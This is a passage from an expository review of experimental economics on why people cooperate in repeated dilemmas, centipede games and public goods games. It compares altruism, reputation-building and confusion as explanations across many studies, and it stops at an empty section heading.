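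Preferences and beliefs can still be measured, but this requires choices of different kinds. Hausman accepts that if a person's preferences are stable and satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, one can in principle work out both her utilities and her probabilities from her choices among lotteries. For example, an experimenter could let a player choose between 800 points for each of two players and 1000 for herself alone. If the other player had no move, his likely behaviour would be irrelevant, and her choice would bear on her altruism. The experimenter could then offer her a choice between a prize if another player cooperates and the same prize with a known probability. The probability at which she switches would show how likely she thinks that player is to cooperate.

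Even these choices are informative only if she understands them and believes that the experimenter will pay. They are also most informative if what she wants doesn't influence what she expects. *Rational Decisions* (Binmore, 2009) makes this a principle of rational choice and uses Aesop's fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach must be sour, as an example of breaking it. Players in a dilemma may well break it too through social projection, the assumption that others are like them. Altruists would then tend to be optimists, and comparing optimists with pessimists would partly mean comparing altruists with selfish players.

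## Does cooperation depend on the prospect of future rounds?

In the reputation model, nobody should cooperate in a one-shot game or in the last round of a repeated one, whereas an altruist may still have a reason to. Experimenters can therefore compare the two explanations by keeping the payoffs the same, changing only whether the players will meet again, and measuring how much cooperation remains.

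Repetition encourages altruists to cooperate too, so more cooperation in repeated games doesn't prove that selfish players are building reputations. In a game where each player gets 800 points if both cooperate, 350 if both defect, and 1000 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0, a player with a warm glow worth 300 points from cooperating needs more than a one in three chance of a cooperative partner to cooperate in a single round. If the game lasts ten rounds, she needs only a 0.7 percent chance, according to a formula from Cooper and colleagues. She loses at most 50 points by trying cooperation in the first round, and if her partner is cooperative too, they can cooperate for all ten rounds. The timing of cooperation is therefore better evidence of players' motives than the total amount.

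### Ten rounds with the same partner

Cooper and colleagues had 30 people practise with changing partners and then play two ten-round games, with a new partner for the second. The payoffs were the same as in their one-shot experiment, where cooperation settled at 22 percent. With a fixed partner, people cooperated 52 percent of the time in the first game and 57 percent in the second. The rate stayed above 50 percent through round nine, then fell to 23 percent (14 of 60 choices) in the last round, almost exactly the one-shot rate.

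So the prospect of future rounds seems to account for more than half of the cooperation in the earlier rounds. The reputation model can't explain the 23 percent that remained at the end, and it also gets the timing wrong. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues tested, selfish players randomise, which they will do only if cooperating and defecting are worth the same to them. Let P be the chance that her partner cooperates in this round, and P′ the chance that he cooperates in the next one if both cooperate now. Cooperating costs her 200 points now if he cooperates, but gives her a chance P′ of exploiting him next round for an extra 650. If he defects, cooperating costs her 350. The two options are equal when

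P(650P′ − 200) = 350(1 − P).

Each time a player's partner cooperates, Bayes' rule divides her suspicion that he is a conditional cooperator by P, the probability she had given to his cooperating in that round. Selfish players have a reason to cooperate in round nine only if that suspicion has reached 31 percent by then. Working backwards shows that it can start as low as 0.6 percent. But it can grow that much only if most selfish players defect early on, so that anyone still cooperating looks unusual. The predicted cooperation rate therefore starts at almost 70 percent and is below 10 percent by round five, when the real players were still cooperating more than half the time.

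Cooper and colleagues also checked whether each pair fitted the reputation model, meaning that nobody cooperated after either player had defected, and nobody cooperated in the last round. Only 3 of the 30 pairs passed. But the test is severe, because a single mistake can fail a pair. Cooper and colleagues estimated that selfish players in one-shot games cooperate by mistake 14 percent of the time on average. At that rate, only about 30 percent of selfish pairs who meant to defect in each of the last five rounds would pass.

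Altruism alone does not explain the cooperation either. If only altruists cooperate, two altruists paired together will recognise each other in the first round and cooperate to the end, while every other pair will stop cooperating. The cooperation rate should then be flat from round two onwards, with no drop in round ten. Since both partners must be altruists, a rate above 50 percent would require more than 70 percent of players to be altruists. But with that many altruists, selfish players would do better to imitate them, because in a ten-round game even an 8 percent chance of meeting a conditional cooperator makes cooperation worth trying.

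Cooper and colleagues considered a model in which some players are altruists and the selfish ones build reputations. The model can explain why cooperation is higher in repeated games and why it drops in the last round. About 30 percent of pairs fitted the model perfectly, but the model predicts that cooperation will fall much earlier than it did.

### Changing what players expect of a partner

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the reputation model by changing players' beliefs. Each player made 200 choices. One group changed partners after every choice, and a second played 20 ten-round games, each with a new partner. The other two groups also played ten-round games, but they might face a computer programmed to play Tit-for-Tat. The chance of this was 50 percent in one group and 0.1 percent in the other.

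With these payoffs, a selfish player should try cooperating if she thinks the chance of a Tit-for-Tat partner is above about 15 percent, and the 50 percent chance is well above that. But an altruist has less reason to cooperate if her partner may be a machine that gains nothing from it. In the results summarised by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the group with the 50 percent chance cooperated most and the group that kept changing partners cooperated least. The other two groups were in between and did not differ significantly. Players evidently cooperated more when they had better reason to expect their partner to reciprocate.

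But the players who changed partners every time also cooperated, although they had no reputation to protect. Andreoni and Miller report that this cooperation did not deteriorate even after 200 one-shot games, and attribute it to the "homemade altruism" that people bring with them. They also describe reputations as "well-deserved", because they found that players' belief in altruistic partners may have been about right. If so, the selfish players who cooperated were not making a mistake, and altruism indirectly caused their cooperation too.

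Cooper and colleagues saw similar overall patterns but rejected the reputation model, partly because they tested whether individual pairs follow the equilibrium, and most don't. Andreoni and Miller asked instead whether cooperation rises when players have more reason to build a reputation, which it does. Average cooperation can decline over ten rounds even when many pairs play erratically.

The players also differed in experience. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the original data from both experiments and give these cooperation rates for the ten-round games without computers:

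| | Cooper and colleagues, first game | Cooper and colleagues, second and last game | Andreoni and Miller, first game | Andreoni and Miller, twentieth and last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 52% | 57% | 17% | 47% |
| First round | 60% | 67% | 36% | 86% |
| Last round | 20% | 27% | 14% | 0% |

Andreoni and Miller's players became much more like reputation builders with practice. In their first game, they cooperated little at the start and sometimes at the end. By the twentieth, most cooperated at the start and none did at the end. Cooper and colleagues' players might have changed in the same way if they had played more than two games. The payoffs may also help to explain why Andreoni and Miller's players were less cooperative at first. Relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, their extra reward for exploiting a cooperator was almost four times as large as in Cooper and colleagues'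 experiment.

### Moving the stakes from one round to the other

Andreoni and Samuelson varied how much the second round of a game was worth relative to the first. They had 110 students play 20 two-round games each, with a new partner for each game. In each round, a player could either keep x points or give her partner 3x. The values of x for the two rounds added up to 10, but the split varied from game to game. When x was above zero in both rounds, players cooperated 44 percent of the time in the first round and 20 percent in the second.

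As the stakes moved to the second round, first-round cooperation rose from 13 to 78 percent. That looks like strong evidence for reputation, but moving the stakes changes two things at once. It makes the future more valuable, and it also makes cooperation in the first round cheaper. To separate these effects, one can compare first rounds with second rounds that had the same stakes:

| Points a player could keep in the round | Cooperation when it was the first round | Cooperation when it was the second round |
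|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 38% |
| 3 | 67% | 22% |
| 5 | 42% | 14% |
| 7 | 16% | 13% |
| 9 | 17% | 8% |
| 10 | 13% | 10% |

The prospect of a valuable future round clearly makes players more cooperative. In the top row, first-round players still had nine points to play for, and they cooperated 40 percentage points more often than second-round players facing the same choice. In the bottom row, only one round was worth any points, and players behaved much the same whether it came first or second. The small difference isn't statistically significant.

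The right-hand column is harder to explain with the reputation model, because the second round is the last. Simple altruism doesn't explain it well either. Cooperating always costs a player x and gives her partner 3x, so an altruist cooperates only if she puts a weight above one third on her partner's payoff, whatever the stakes. A warm glow of fixed size does predict more cooperation when cooperating costs less, and so does decision error.

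Most players who cooperated in the first round did not cooperate in the second. In 232 games where both rounds had something at stake, both players cooperated in the first round. Both cooperated again in only 26 of these games, and both defected in 127. If most early cooperators had been altruists who trusted each other, far more of them would have continued to cooperate.

First-round cooperation rose gradually, and Andreoni and Samuelson take this as support for their own model, in which people's taste for cooperation varies widely. A selfish player gives up x₁ points by cooperating in the first round and gains 3x₂ if her partner plays Tit-for-Tat. She should therefore cooperate if she thinks the chance of having such a partner is above x₁/3x₂, which is 33 percent when the stakes are equal and 4 percent when the split is one and nine. If all selfish players held the same belief, they would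 all switch from defecting to cooperating at the same split. But if their beliefs differed, some would switch earlier than others and the overall rate would rise gradually, so differences in belief could produce the same curve as differences in taste.

### Learning when to stop

Economists have long disagreed about whether people learn to reason backwards in a repeated dilemma. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 ten-round games and found that the round in which they intended to defect moved earlier with practice, from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. Andreoni and Miller's data showed the opposite trend, with the first defection moving from round 1.5 to round 5.5 on average as players gained practice.

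Embrey and colleagues resolved this contradiction by reanalysing five earlier experiments, with 340 players, and running a new one. They looked for threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a planned round, or until her partner defects, and defects from then on. In the first game of the older experiments, only about half of players' records fitted such a strategy, because many players switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. By the last game, 79 percent fitted. Players who learn to stick to a threshold strategy make fewer stray defections early in the game, so the average first defection comes later even if they are no more cooperative than before.

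Meanwhile, players who already use thresholds learn to stop sooner. If a player expects her partner to start defecting in round seven, her best plan is to start in round six, and he may then do better by starting in round five. This is backward induction carried out through experience. In the most cooperative version of the new experiment, which had eight rounds, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Whether the average first defection comes earlier or later depends on which kind of learning is faster.

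The new experiment also tested the common explanation that people cooperate more in longer games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. But longer games also make cooperation more valuable. Embrey and colleagues used two sets of payoffs, both of which paid 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. Exploiting a cooperator paid 87 in the harder set and 63 in the easier one, while being exploited paid 5 and 22, respectively.

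Suppose a player thinks her partner will either defect throughout or cooperate until she defects. With the harder payoffs and eight rounds, cooperating throughout rather than defecting throughout gains her 48 points against a cooperative partner and loses her 34 against a defector. She should cooperate if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 34/(34 + 48), or 41 percent. With the easier payoffs and four rounds, she would gain 24 or lose 17, so the threshold is again 41 percent. If cooperation depended on the difficulty of backward induction, the eight-round version should produce more cooperation than the four-round one.

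| Payoffs and length | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, four rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Harder, eight rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easier, four rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easier, eight rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two versions with the 41 percent threshold, even though one was twice as long. The players seem to have weighed what they could gain from a cooperative partner against what they could lose to a defector. Any difficulty they had reasoning backwards added little to their cooperation.

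The low rates in the last column show that few players, if any, cooperated whatever happened. Even the most cooperative of Embrey and colleagues' players defected at least 34 times. But conditional cooperators also defect in the last round if they expect their partners to, so these rates don't show that players cared only about their own points.

To see how more practice would affect cooperation, Embrey and colleagues estimated how each player learned and then simulated a thousand games. In the easier eight-round version, first-round cooperation declined slowly but stayed above 80 percent for a very long time. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10 percent. When they left the most cooperative players out of the simulation, cooperation unravelled only a little faster. This suggests that cooperation lasts only partly because selfish players hope to meet such people.

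Committed cooperators seem to have played a larger role in a much longer experiment by Mao and colleagues, described in Embrey and colleagues' literature review. In it, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. For about a week, the first defection moved to earlier rounds as people played more games, but then cooperation largely stabilised. Some 40 percent of the players never defected first, even when this cost them significant money. A selfish player with 400 games' experience should have learned to defect before her partner did, so a preference for cooperating is the more natural explanation for this group.

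Other players fail to defect from the start because they underestimate their partners. In an experiment by Kagel and McGee, also in the review, teams of two discussed their moves. They tried to guess when the other team would defect so that they could defect one round earlier, but did not consider that the other team might be planning the same thing. This simple mistaken belief had nothing to do with whether the other team was altruistic, and the teams themselves wanted only to defect first.

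### Passing a growing pot

In a repeated dilemma, players have to learn to use threshold strategies. In the centipede game they have no choice, because the game is over as soon as one player stops cooperating. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, used a version with two pots of money, one four times as large as the other. The players take turns. Whoever takes gets the larger pot and leaves the smaller one to the other player, and every pass doubles both pots. With four moves, the payoffs were:

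| Game ends when | She gets | He gets |
|---|---|---|
| She takes on move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| He takes on move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| She takes on move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| He takes on move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

The player who moves last does better by taking $3.20 than by passing and getting $1.60, so by backward induction a selfish first player should take the 40 cents at once. But according to Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), only one of the 138 participants took at every opportunity, and nine passed every time. Across all versions of the experiment, just 37 of 662 games ended on the first move.

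A little altruism could explain this. If she passes and he takes on the next move, she loses 20 cents and he gains 70, so she should pass if she puts a weight above 0.29 on his payoff. The ratio of loss to gain is the same on every move, so a player with this weight should always pass, even on the last move.

A selfish player may also pass. On the first move, she risks 20 cents for the chance to take $1.60 on move three instead of 40 cents now. This is worthwhile if she thinks the other player has more than a one in seven chance of passing. Most people did pass on their first move, so a selfish player who expected this and passed was well informed and chose well. She relied only on rationality and selfishness not being common knowledge.

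McKelvey and Palfrey combined these motives in a version of the reputation model. They estimated that about 5 percent of players were altruists who always passed. The others were selfish, knew that some players were altruists, and sometimes passed to be taken for one. In this model, selfish players become more likely to take as the pot grows, and the real players also became more likely to do so.

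The model also needed two kinds of mistake: errors in action, where a player means to take but passes, and errors in belief, where she misjudges how likely the other player is to be an altruist. Either can make her pass on the first move. Of the two, only an error in action can make her pass on the last move, because the other player has no moves left and her beliefs about him no longer matter. A pass on the last move is therefore a sign of altruism or an error in action, while an early pass could also come from an error in belief.

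Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey then removed the main reason for an altruist to pass. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, the two pots started equal, and each pass moved some money from one pot to the other without adding any. If she passes and he takes, she now loses as much as he gains, so she would need to care about his payoff at least as much as her own. Someone who wants a fair outcome should take at once, while the pots are equal. Yet Engineering & Science reports that more than half the games went beyond the first move, although all ended early.

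Fey and colleagues used a model called quantal response equilibrium to explain both experiments. In this model everyone means to take but sometimes passes by mistake, and people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more money. Players also know that others make mistakes, so it can be worth passing once in the hope that the other player will pass by mistake. The model fitted the results of both experiments without assuming any altruists. Some players in the original game, where only 6 percent of games ended on the first move, may still have passed for altruistic reasons, but passing alone is weak evidence of altruism.

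A player who always takes on her first move never finds out whether the other player would have passed, so she may remain too pessimistic about others however often she plays this game. Telling her how a large group of earlier players chose would correct her belief without changing how much she cares about other players.

Cox and colleagues tried a similar disclosure in a repeated dilemma where one player moves first in each round. According to Embrey and colleagues, the first mover saw how her partner had played in an earlier experiment. If cooperation depended on doubt about whether a partner was selfish, this information should have reduced cooperation, but players cooperated more. Cox and colleagues explain the result with a model in which players guess how long a partner will keep cooperating, without considering how he will respond to their own plans. The records may also have helped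 genuine conditional cooperators recognise one another.

*Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) compares the explanations directly, using 16 centipede games designed so that the explanations predict different choices. In some games the total payoff grew with each pass, and in others it stayed the same, shrank or varied. Players wrote down their plan for every game and learned nothing about others' choices until the end. A statistical model then sorted the players by the explanation that best fitted their 16 plans. The candidates included backward induction, several kinds of concern for others, the reputation model, quantal response and level-k thinking.

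In level-k thinking, a player assumes that others think fewer steps ahead than she does, and makes the best choice given that assumption. She is selfish and reasons correctly, but her belief about others may be false. Iriberri and colleagues found that level-k thinking and quantal response explained most departures from backward induction, each for different people. Concern for others and the reputation model explained very little.

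These results favour mistaken beliefs and decision errors over altruism more clearly than any of the repeated-dilemma experiments do. However, the method assigns each person the one explanation that fits best, so someone who cares a little about others but mainly misjudges what they will do may count as a level-k thinker. And because the players had no feedback, the results describe how people approach an unfamiliar game. The same people might play differently after a hundred games, with a chance to correct their beliefs.

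## Do people cooperate when no other person can benefit?

A player who cares about other people's payoffs has no reason to cooperate if nobody else gets a payoff, but a selfish player who cooperates because she misunderstands the game will keep cooperating. An experimenter can therefore remove other people's gains and see how much cooperation remains.

When no other person can benefit, the cooperation that remains need not all come from confusion. Players would still make decision errors, and some might still feel a warm glow, meaning satisfaction from the act of cooperating itself. Much of the disagreement about these experiments is over how much of this cooperation comes from confusion.

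### Paying players by rank

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, made the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion. 120 economics students played ten rounds of a public goods game, in groups of five that changed every round so nobody could build a reputation. Each student had 60 tokens per round. A player earned one cent for each token she kept, while each token she gave earned half a cent for every member of the group, including herself. Giving a token therefore cost her half a cent and earned the other four members two cents in total, so an altruist should give if w, the weight she puts on others' payoffs, is above 0.25.

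Forty students played by these standard rules. Another forty earned points in the same way, but their pay depended on how their points ranked within the group. The top player got 95 cents, and the others got 87, 80, 73 and 65. Giving nothing was still the dominant strategy, since every gift lowered the giver's score and raised everyone else's. But the group could no longer gain by cooperating, because the five payments always added up to $4. Any money a player lost by dropping in rank went to the others, so an altruist would give only if she cared about their money more than her own.

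Seeing their rank might also change how people play. The remaining forty students therefore saw their rank but earned money according to their points, as in the standard game. The results were:

| | Standard game | Rank shown, pay by points | Pay by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens given | 44.1% | 22.8% | 12.6% |
| First round | 56.0% | 45.8% | 32.7% |
| Last round | 26.5% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
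| Average share of players who gave something | 72.3% | 56.8% | 25.5% |

Andreoni used the last row to divide the givers by motive. The number who gave even when paid by rank measures confusion. The number of additional givers when players saw their rank but were paid by points measures kindness, which here includes altruism, warm glow and any other taste for cooperating. The standard game had still more givers, who could have been motivated by either confusion or kindness, because information about rank might have cleared up a misunderstanding or turned players' attention from helping each other to finishing first.

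As shares of all those who gave in the standard game, the estimates were:

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 31% | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| Confusion | 81% | 27% | 14% | 33% |
| Either | −13% | 13% | 36% | 23% |

The negative share in round one arises because 36 of the 40 players who saw their rank gave something, compared with 32 in the standard game. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. After the first round, confusion fell quickly and kindness became the larger share, but the share that could be either also grew, to 54 percent in round nine.

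Andreoni summarised the result as about half kindness and half confusion, based on how many people gave. By that measure, someone who gave one token counts as much as someone who gave 60. The split is less certain if one counts tokens. Over all ten rounds, 28 percent of the tokens given in the standard game would be due to confusion and 23 percent to kindness, while 48 percent could be due to either, so kindness could account for anything from 23 to 72 percent. The range is so wide because showing people their rank halved the amount they gave but reduced the number of givers by only about a fifth.

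The subtraction also assumes that players are equally confused in all three conditions and that nobody is kind when paid by rank. Andreoni expected that if either assumption was wrong, the method would overstate confusion. Paying by rank gives players another rule to misunderstand, and a very selfless player might still give. One student gave nothing for the first half of the experiment and then everything, to "give others a chance", but the method counts this student as confused.

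The opposite error is also possible. Paying players by rank makes them rivals, and a student who had misunderstood the standard game might then notice that her gifts put others ahead of her. Her confusion in the standard game would then be counted as kindness. The players who saw their ranks but were paid by points don't rule this out, because they had no financial reason to care about rank.

### Replacing the other players with computers

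In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002), 20 students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds in groups of four, and 32 others each played with three computers instead of people. Giving a token cost a player half a cent. In every round, each computer gave as much as the average player in the human groups had given in that round. Students playing with computers saw on screen, in advance, what the computers would give and a reminder that their choice couldn't affect it.

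Students gave 52.8 percent of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6 percent when they played with computers. If people are equally confused in both cases, confusion accounts for 28.6/52.8, or 54 percent, of the giving. By the same calculation, confusion accounted for about three quarters of the giving in the first round and a quarter in the last. Some students also showed confusion in their questionnaire answers. One wrote that they had "received a larger payoff by investing in the group exchange", which is false for any contribution.

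The estimate of 54 percent for confusion may be too low, because the reminders may have made the game with computers easier to understand. It may also be too high, because Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that people could have given to computers for other reasons. They might have wanted to save the experimenters money or avoid looking greedy, or they might not have believed the instructions. A wish to save the experimenters money can't explain the giving under pay by rank, since Andreoni paid each group $4 whatever its members did. The two methods have different weaknesses, so it is somewhat reassuring that 54 percent falls within the range for confusion in Andreoni's experiment, whether one counts people or tokens.

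Concern for others does not account for all of the remaining 46 percent. The groups of people in Houser and Kurzban's experiment stayed together for all ten rounds, so a selfish player could give early on to encourage the others to keep giving. A player grouped with computers had no such reason to give, because their contributions did not depend on hers.

### Matching the contributions of a computer

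Players in a one-shot game can't give strategically in this way. Experimenters often study such games with the strategy method, in which a player fills in a table showing how much she would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Since the table covers every case, her expectations about the others shouldn't affect her answers. Around 60 percent of people are conditional cooperators, and economists have usually taken this as a sign that these people care about fairness.

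*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found that people divide into the same types when their partners are computers as when their partners are people. People who misunderstood how to earn the most also tended to cooperate more, and passing the usual control questions did not guarantee that someone understood.

This experiment had only 72 participants and an earlier one like it had 40, and neither had the same people fill in the table for both kinds of partner. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people fill it in for both. Each participant had 20 units to keep or give. The instructions explained that the computers would contribute at random and that only the participant's own earnings were at stake.

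| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Gave nothing in any case | 10% | 17% |
| Other patterns | 15% | 15% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

A player who understands the game and cares about fairness should match other people's contributions and give computers nothing. Only 7 percent of participants did this. Another 65 percent were conditional cooperators with both people and computers, and 9 percent gave nothing to either. The 7 percent is a strict count that excludes anyone who gave generously to people and a little to computers. But on average, participants gave computers 89 percent as much as they gave each other.

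Confusion would explain this pattern if selfish players think the most profitable contribution depends on what others give, because they would then match people and computers alike. The table may encourage this belief, since players must fill in 21 answers when a selfish player needs only one. To test whether presentation matters, Burton-Chellew and colleagues filled in the table beforehand for some participants, who could change the numbers freely. With people as partners, average contributions were 6.5 units when the table started with zeros and 8.7 when it started with 20s. With computers, they were 5.3 and 8.2. Each group had only 64 people, but the starting numbers seem to have mattered more than whether anyone else could benefit.

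The 89 percent figure is much higher than Houser and Kurzban's 54 percent, perhaps partly because people who fill in the table only once have no chance to learn from their earnings. The other experiments also found high figures among beginners. In the first round, players gave computers 74 percent of what they gave people, and contributions under pay by rank were 58 percent of those in the standard game.

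### Testing whether players understand

If confusion explains why people give to computers, better instructions should stop them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, ran two experiments with extra training. Participants received feedback on ten control questions and had to answer them all correctly before continuing. They then had to say how much a player should give to benefit herself the most if the rest of her group had given 30 units. Only 2.5 percent of participants in one experiment and 4 percent in the other missed the correct answer, which is zero. Participants still gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of player types differed between games with people and games with computers. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, are the crucial factor when people play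 with each other.

Two groups of critics replied the same year. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that the second experiment had also included a question from Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West. Participants had to say whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but 74 percent of them got this wrong, even after the training.

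The same person can get one question right and the other wrong, because the question about 30 units covers a single case and the other covers every case. She can work out the single case or remember from the training that zero was right. Strømland and colleagues suggest that she may also think her choice can influence what others give in the same round. The question about 30 units would not detect this false belief, because it fixes the others' contributions in advance. The question that 74 percent failed is rather abstract, and some people may have meant only that their earnings depend on others, which is true. Wang and colleagues called it "not directly relevant to the misunderstanding of the game". The true rate of confusion could be anywhere between 4 and 74 percent.

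Better evidence would show whether people who fail such questions also behave differently. In the second experiment they did not behave significantly differently, but only about 19 of the 72 participants had answered correctly. Strømland and colleagues cite a much larger experiment from 2017, in which Toke Fosgaard, Lars Gårn Hansen and Erik Wengström tested 2,042 people. About 40 percent wrongly answered a question like the one about 30 units, although they had passed a quiz beforehand, and the mix of types differed substantially between people who understood and people who didn't.

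Two members of that team, Fosgaard and Wengström, separately objected in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024) that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary training, so they couldn't show that the extra training caused the low rate of confusion. Wang and colleagues' question also tested only whether people knew what was best for themselves. The 2017 experiment had paid people for correct answers to six questions, some of them about what was best for the group, and found that people were confused about both their own interests and the group's. The amount of confusion also changed substantially when the instructions described the choice as taking from the pot instead of giving to it.

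In *Reply to Strømland et al* (2024) and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024), Wang and colleagues argued that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. This is good advice for new experiments, and if trained players still give more to people than to computers, that is evidence of a social motive. But it doesn't show how much of the cooperation in older experiments came from players who had less training.

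A simpler way to reduce confusion is to explain the incentives to people. In an experiment in Munich, 93 students played in groups of three. Of these, 45 read an extra paragraph explaining that giving nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, that giving everything was best for the group, and that anyone who gave more than the others would end up with less. Among these students, 67 percent were conditional cooperators, compared with 60 percent of the rest. Before they knew anything about the others, they contributed an average of 8.0 units out of 20, compared with 9.2 for the rest. Neither difference was significant, and the experimenters concluded that confusion was unlikely to explain cooperation.

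The result rules out the idea that people give only because nobody has told them that keeping everything pays more. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for confusion, because the experiment could reliably detect only a fall in giving of at least 3.8 units, about 40 percent of what the uninformed students gave. The extra paragraph also didn't significantly raise scores on the control questions, so it may not have taught the students much.

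Asking people whether they understood is less useful, because a player who wrongly thinks that giving earns her the most has no reason to report a problem. In Struwe and colleagues' experiments, only 2.8 percent said they hadn't fully understood, and leaving them out did not change the results. Tests of understanding have not consistently predicted giving. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found that people who misunderstood gave more, while Isler and colleagues found no significant difference in their one-round game.

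### Do people follow social norms with machines?

The main objection to using computer partners is that people may give to them without being confused. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main motive. Someone used to doing her share may feel uncomfortable doing less, even if she knows that the rest of the group are computers. Her giving would then come from a kind of warm glow, and researchers who subtract what people give to computers would wrongly count that giving as confusion.

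People sometimes apply ideas of fairness to machines. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, participants cooperated 60 percent of the time with an opponent they knew was a computer when both sides had contributed equally beforehand, compared with an average of 47 percent across 130 one-shot experiments. Their choices depended strongly on who had contributed what, as though the computer had made an effort and deserved something for it. Misreading the payoffs would not easily explain this pattern.

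Burton-Chellew and colleagues discuss another experiment in which people who said they treated computers like humans also cooperated with them more. The researchers point out that a confused player who matches whatever her partners do could also say she treats computers like humans. They add that if people cooperate with computers out of misplaced habit, they could do the same with strangers in anonymous games, without being concerned for them. This is a fair reason not to assume that giving in the laboratory is altruistic, but it doesn't show that the giver is confused, since a person can follow a habit while knowing what it costs her.

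People's stated motives give some support to the view that cooperation comes from confusion. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* reports that more than half of participants said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves. Most also showed confusion when they played with computers or answered direct questions. If someone wants only to make money but still contributes when playing with computers, confusion is a better explanation than a norm.

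Another test is to hide the other players. Live Science describes a version of the public goods game in which participants put money into a "black box", which returned an amount set by an equation. They didn't know anyone else was involved, so they had no norm of sharing to follow, but they contributed about as much as people do in the standard game. However, they also didn't know how the box worked and may have chosen at random. Random choices average about half of a player's money, which is close to what many people give at the start of a standard game, so the similarity could be a coincidence. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game (2012)* also limited what players knew, and concluded that confusion does not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are.

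Fosgaard and Wengström cite Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler's finding that people gave less to computers when the instructions called contributions "donations" instead of "investments". A norm of generosity should be at least as strong for donations, so players may have given more under the other label because "investment" suggested they would profit. But "donation" might also have reminded players that nobody was there to receive one, which would weaken the norm.

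In *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, Shen, He and colleagues (2024) added computer players that always cooperated and varied whether people knew about them. They concluded that people are biased towards helping others, but not so strongly that they always pass up a chance to earn more.

The most direct test of the norm explanation keeps human partners but changes the number the player can match. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, had 191 people fill in several tables. Players were in groups of four with 10 tokens each, and each token given returned 0.75 to every member. In the usual version, the number at the top of each column was the average contribution of the other three. In another version, it was the average of three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution. An altruist might still give in this version,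 since people would benefit, but neither altruism nor a norm of matching others would give a player a reason to vary her contribution with the number.

In the usual version, participants gave 0.50 tokens more for each extra token the others gave. When a meaningless number replaced the others' contribution, they still gave 0.32 tokens more for each one-unit increase in that number. About two thirds of the apparent conditional cooperation therefore had nothing to do with other people. Based on two intermediate versions, an aversion to unequal payoffs accounted for about a quarter of the total, imitation of others for about a tenth, and reciprocity for almost nothing.

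People who fill in several similar tables might not notice the differences between them. Katuščák and Miklánek therefore repeated the two main versions with 120 new participants, who each saw only one. The instructions now stated that the random number had no connection with the others' contributions, and a quiz tested whether participants had understood. The increase was 0.48 tokens when participants responded to the others' contributions and 0.28 when they responded to the random number. Among people with perfect quiz scores, the increases were 0.54 and 0.24, which reduces the unexplained share to 45 percent. People who understood better responded more to each other and less to the meaningless number, although neither difference from the full sample was statistically significant.

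People may follow a meaningless number even if they understand the payoffs. Their answers may move towards any number they see, or they may guess that the experimenters want higher answers. Katuščák and Miklánek estimate that guesses about what the experimenters want explain at most 22 percent of the effect. They attribute between a third and a half of conditional cooperation to real social motives, considerably more than the comparison of people with computers suggests.

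## Why does cooperation decline with repetition?

In most public goods experiments, people start by giving about half their tokens and then give less as the game goes on. One explanation is that many players are conditional cooperators who expect too much of the others at first and cut back when they see how little the others give. Another is that many are selfish players who misunderstand the game at first and cut back as they learn that they earn more by giving less. Both explanations involve a mistaken belief, but the conditional cooperators are mistaken about other people rather than the game, and they also want to do their share.

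Average contributions can't show whether cooperation declines because players respond to what others give or because they learn that giving loses them money. If everyone in a group gives 10 tokens in the first round and then 90 percent of the previous round's average, the averages over four rounds are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.3. A large group of confused selfish players would produce the same averages if they also started at 10 tokens and, after each round, a tenth of those still giving discovered that it loses them money and stopped. To distinguish the two explanations, experimenters have to record what players expect of each other or control what players can learn.

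### Giving less than others give

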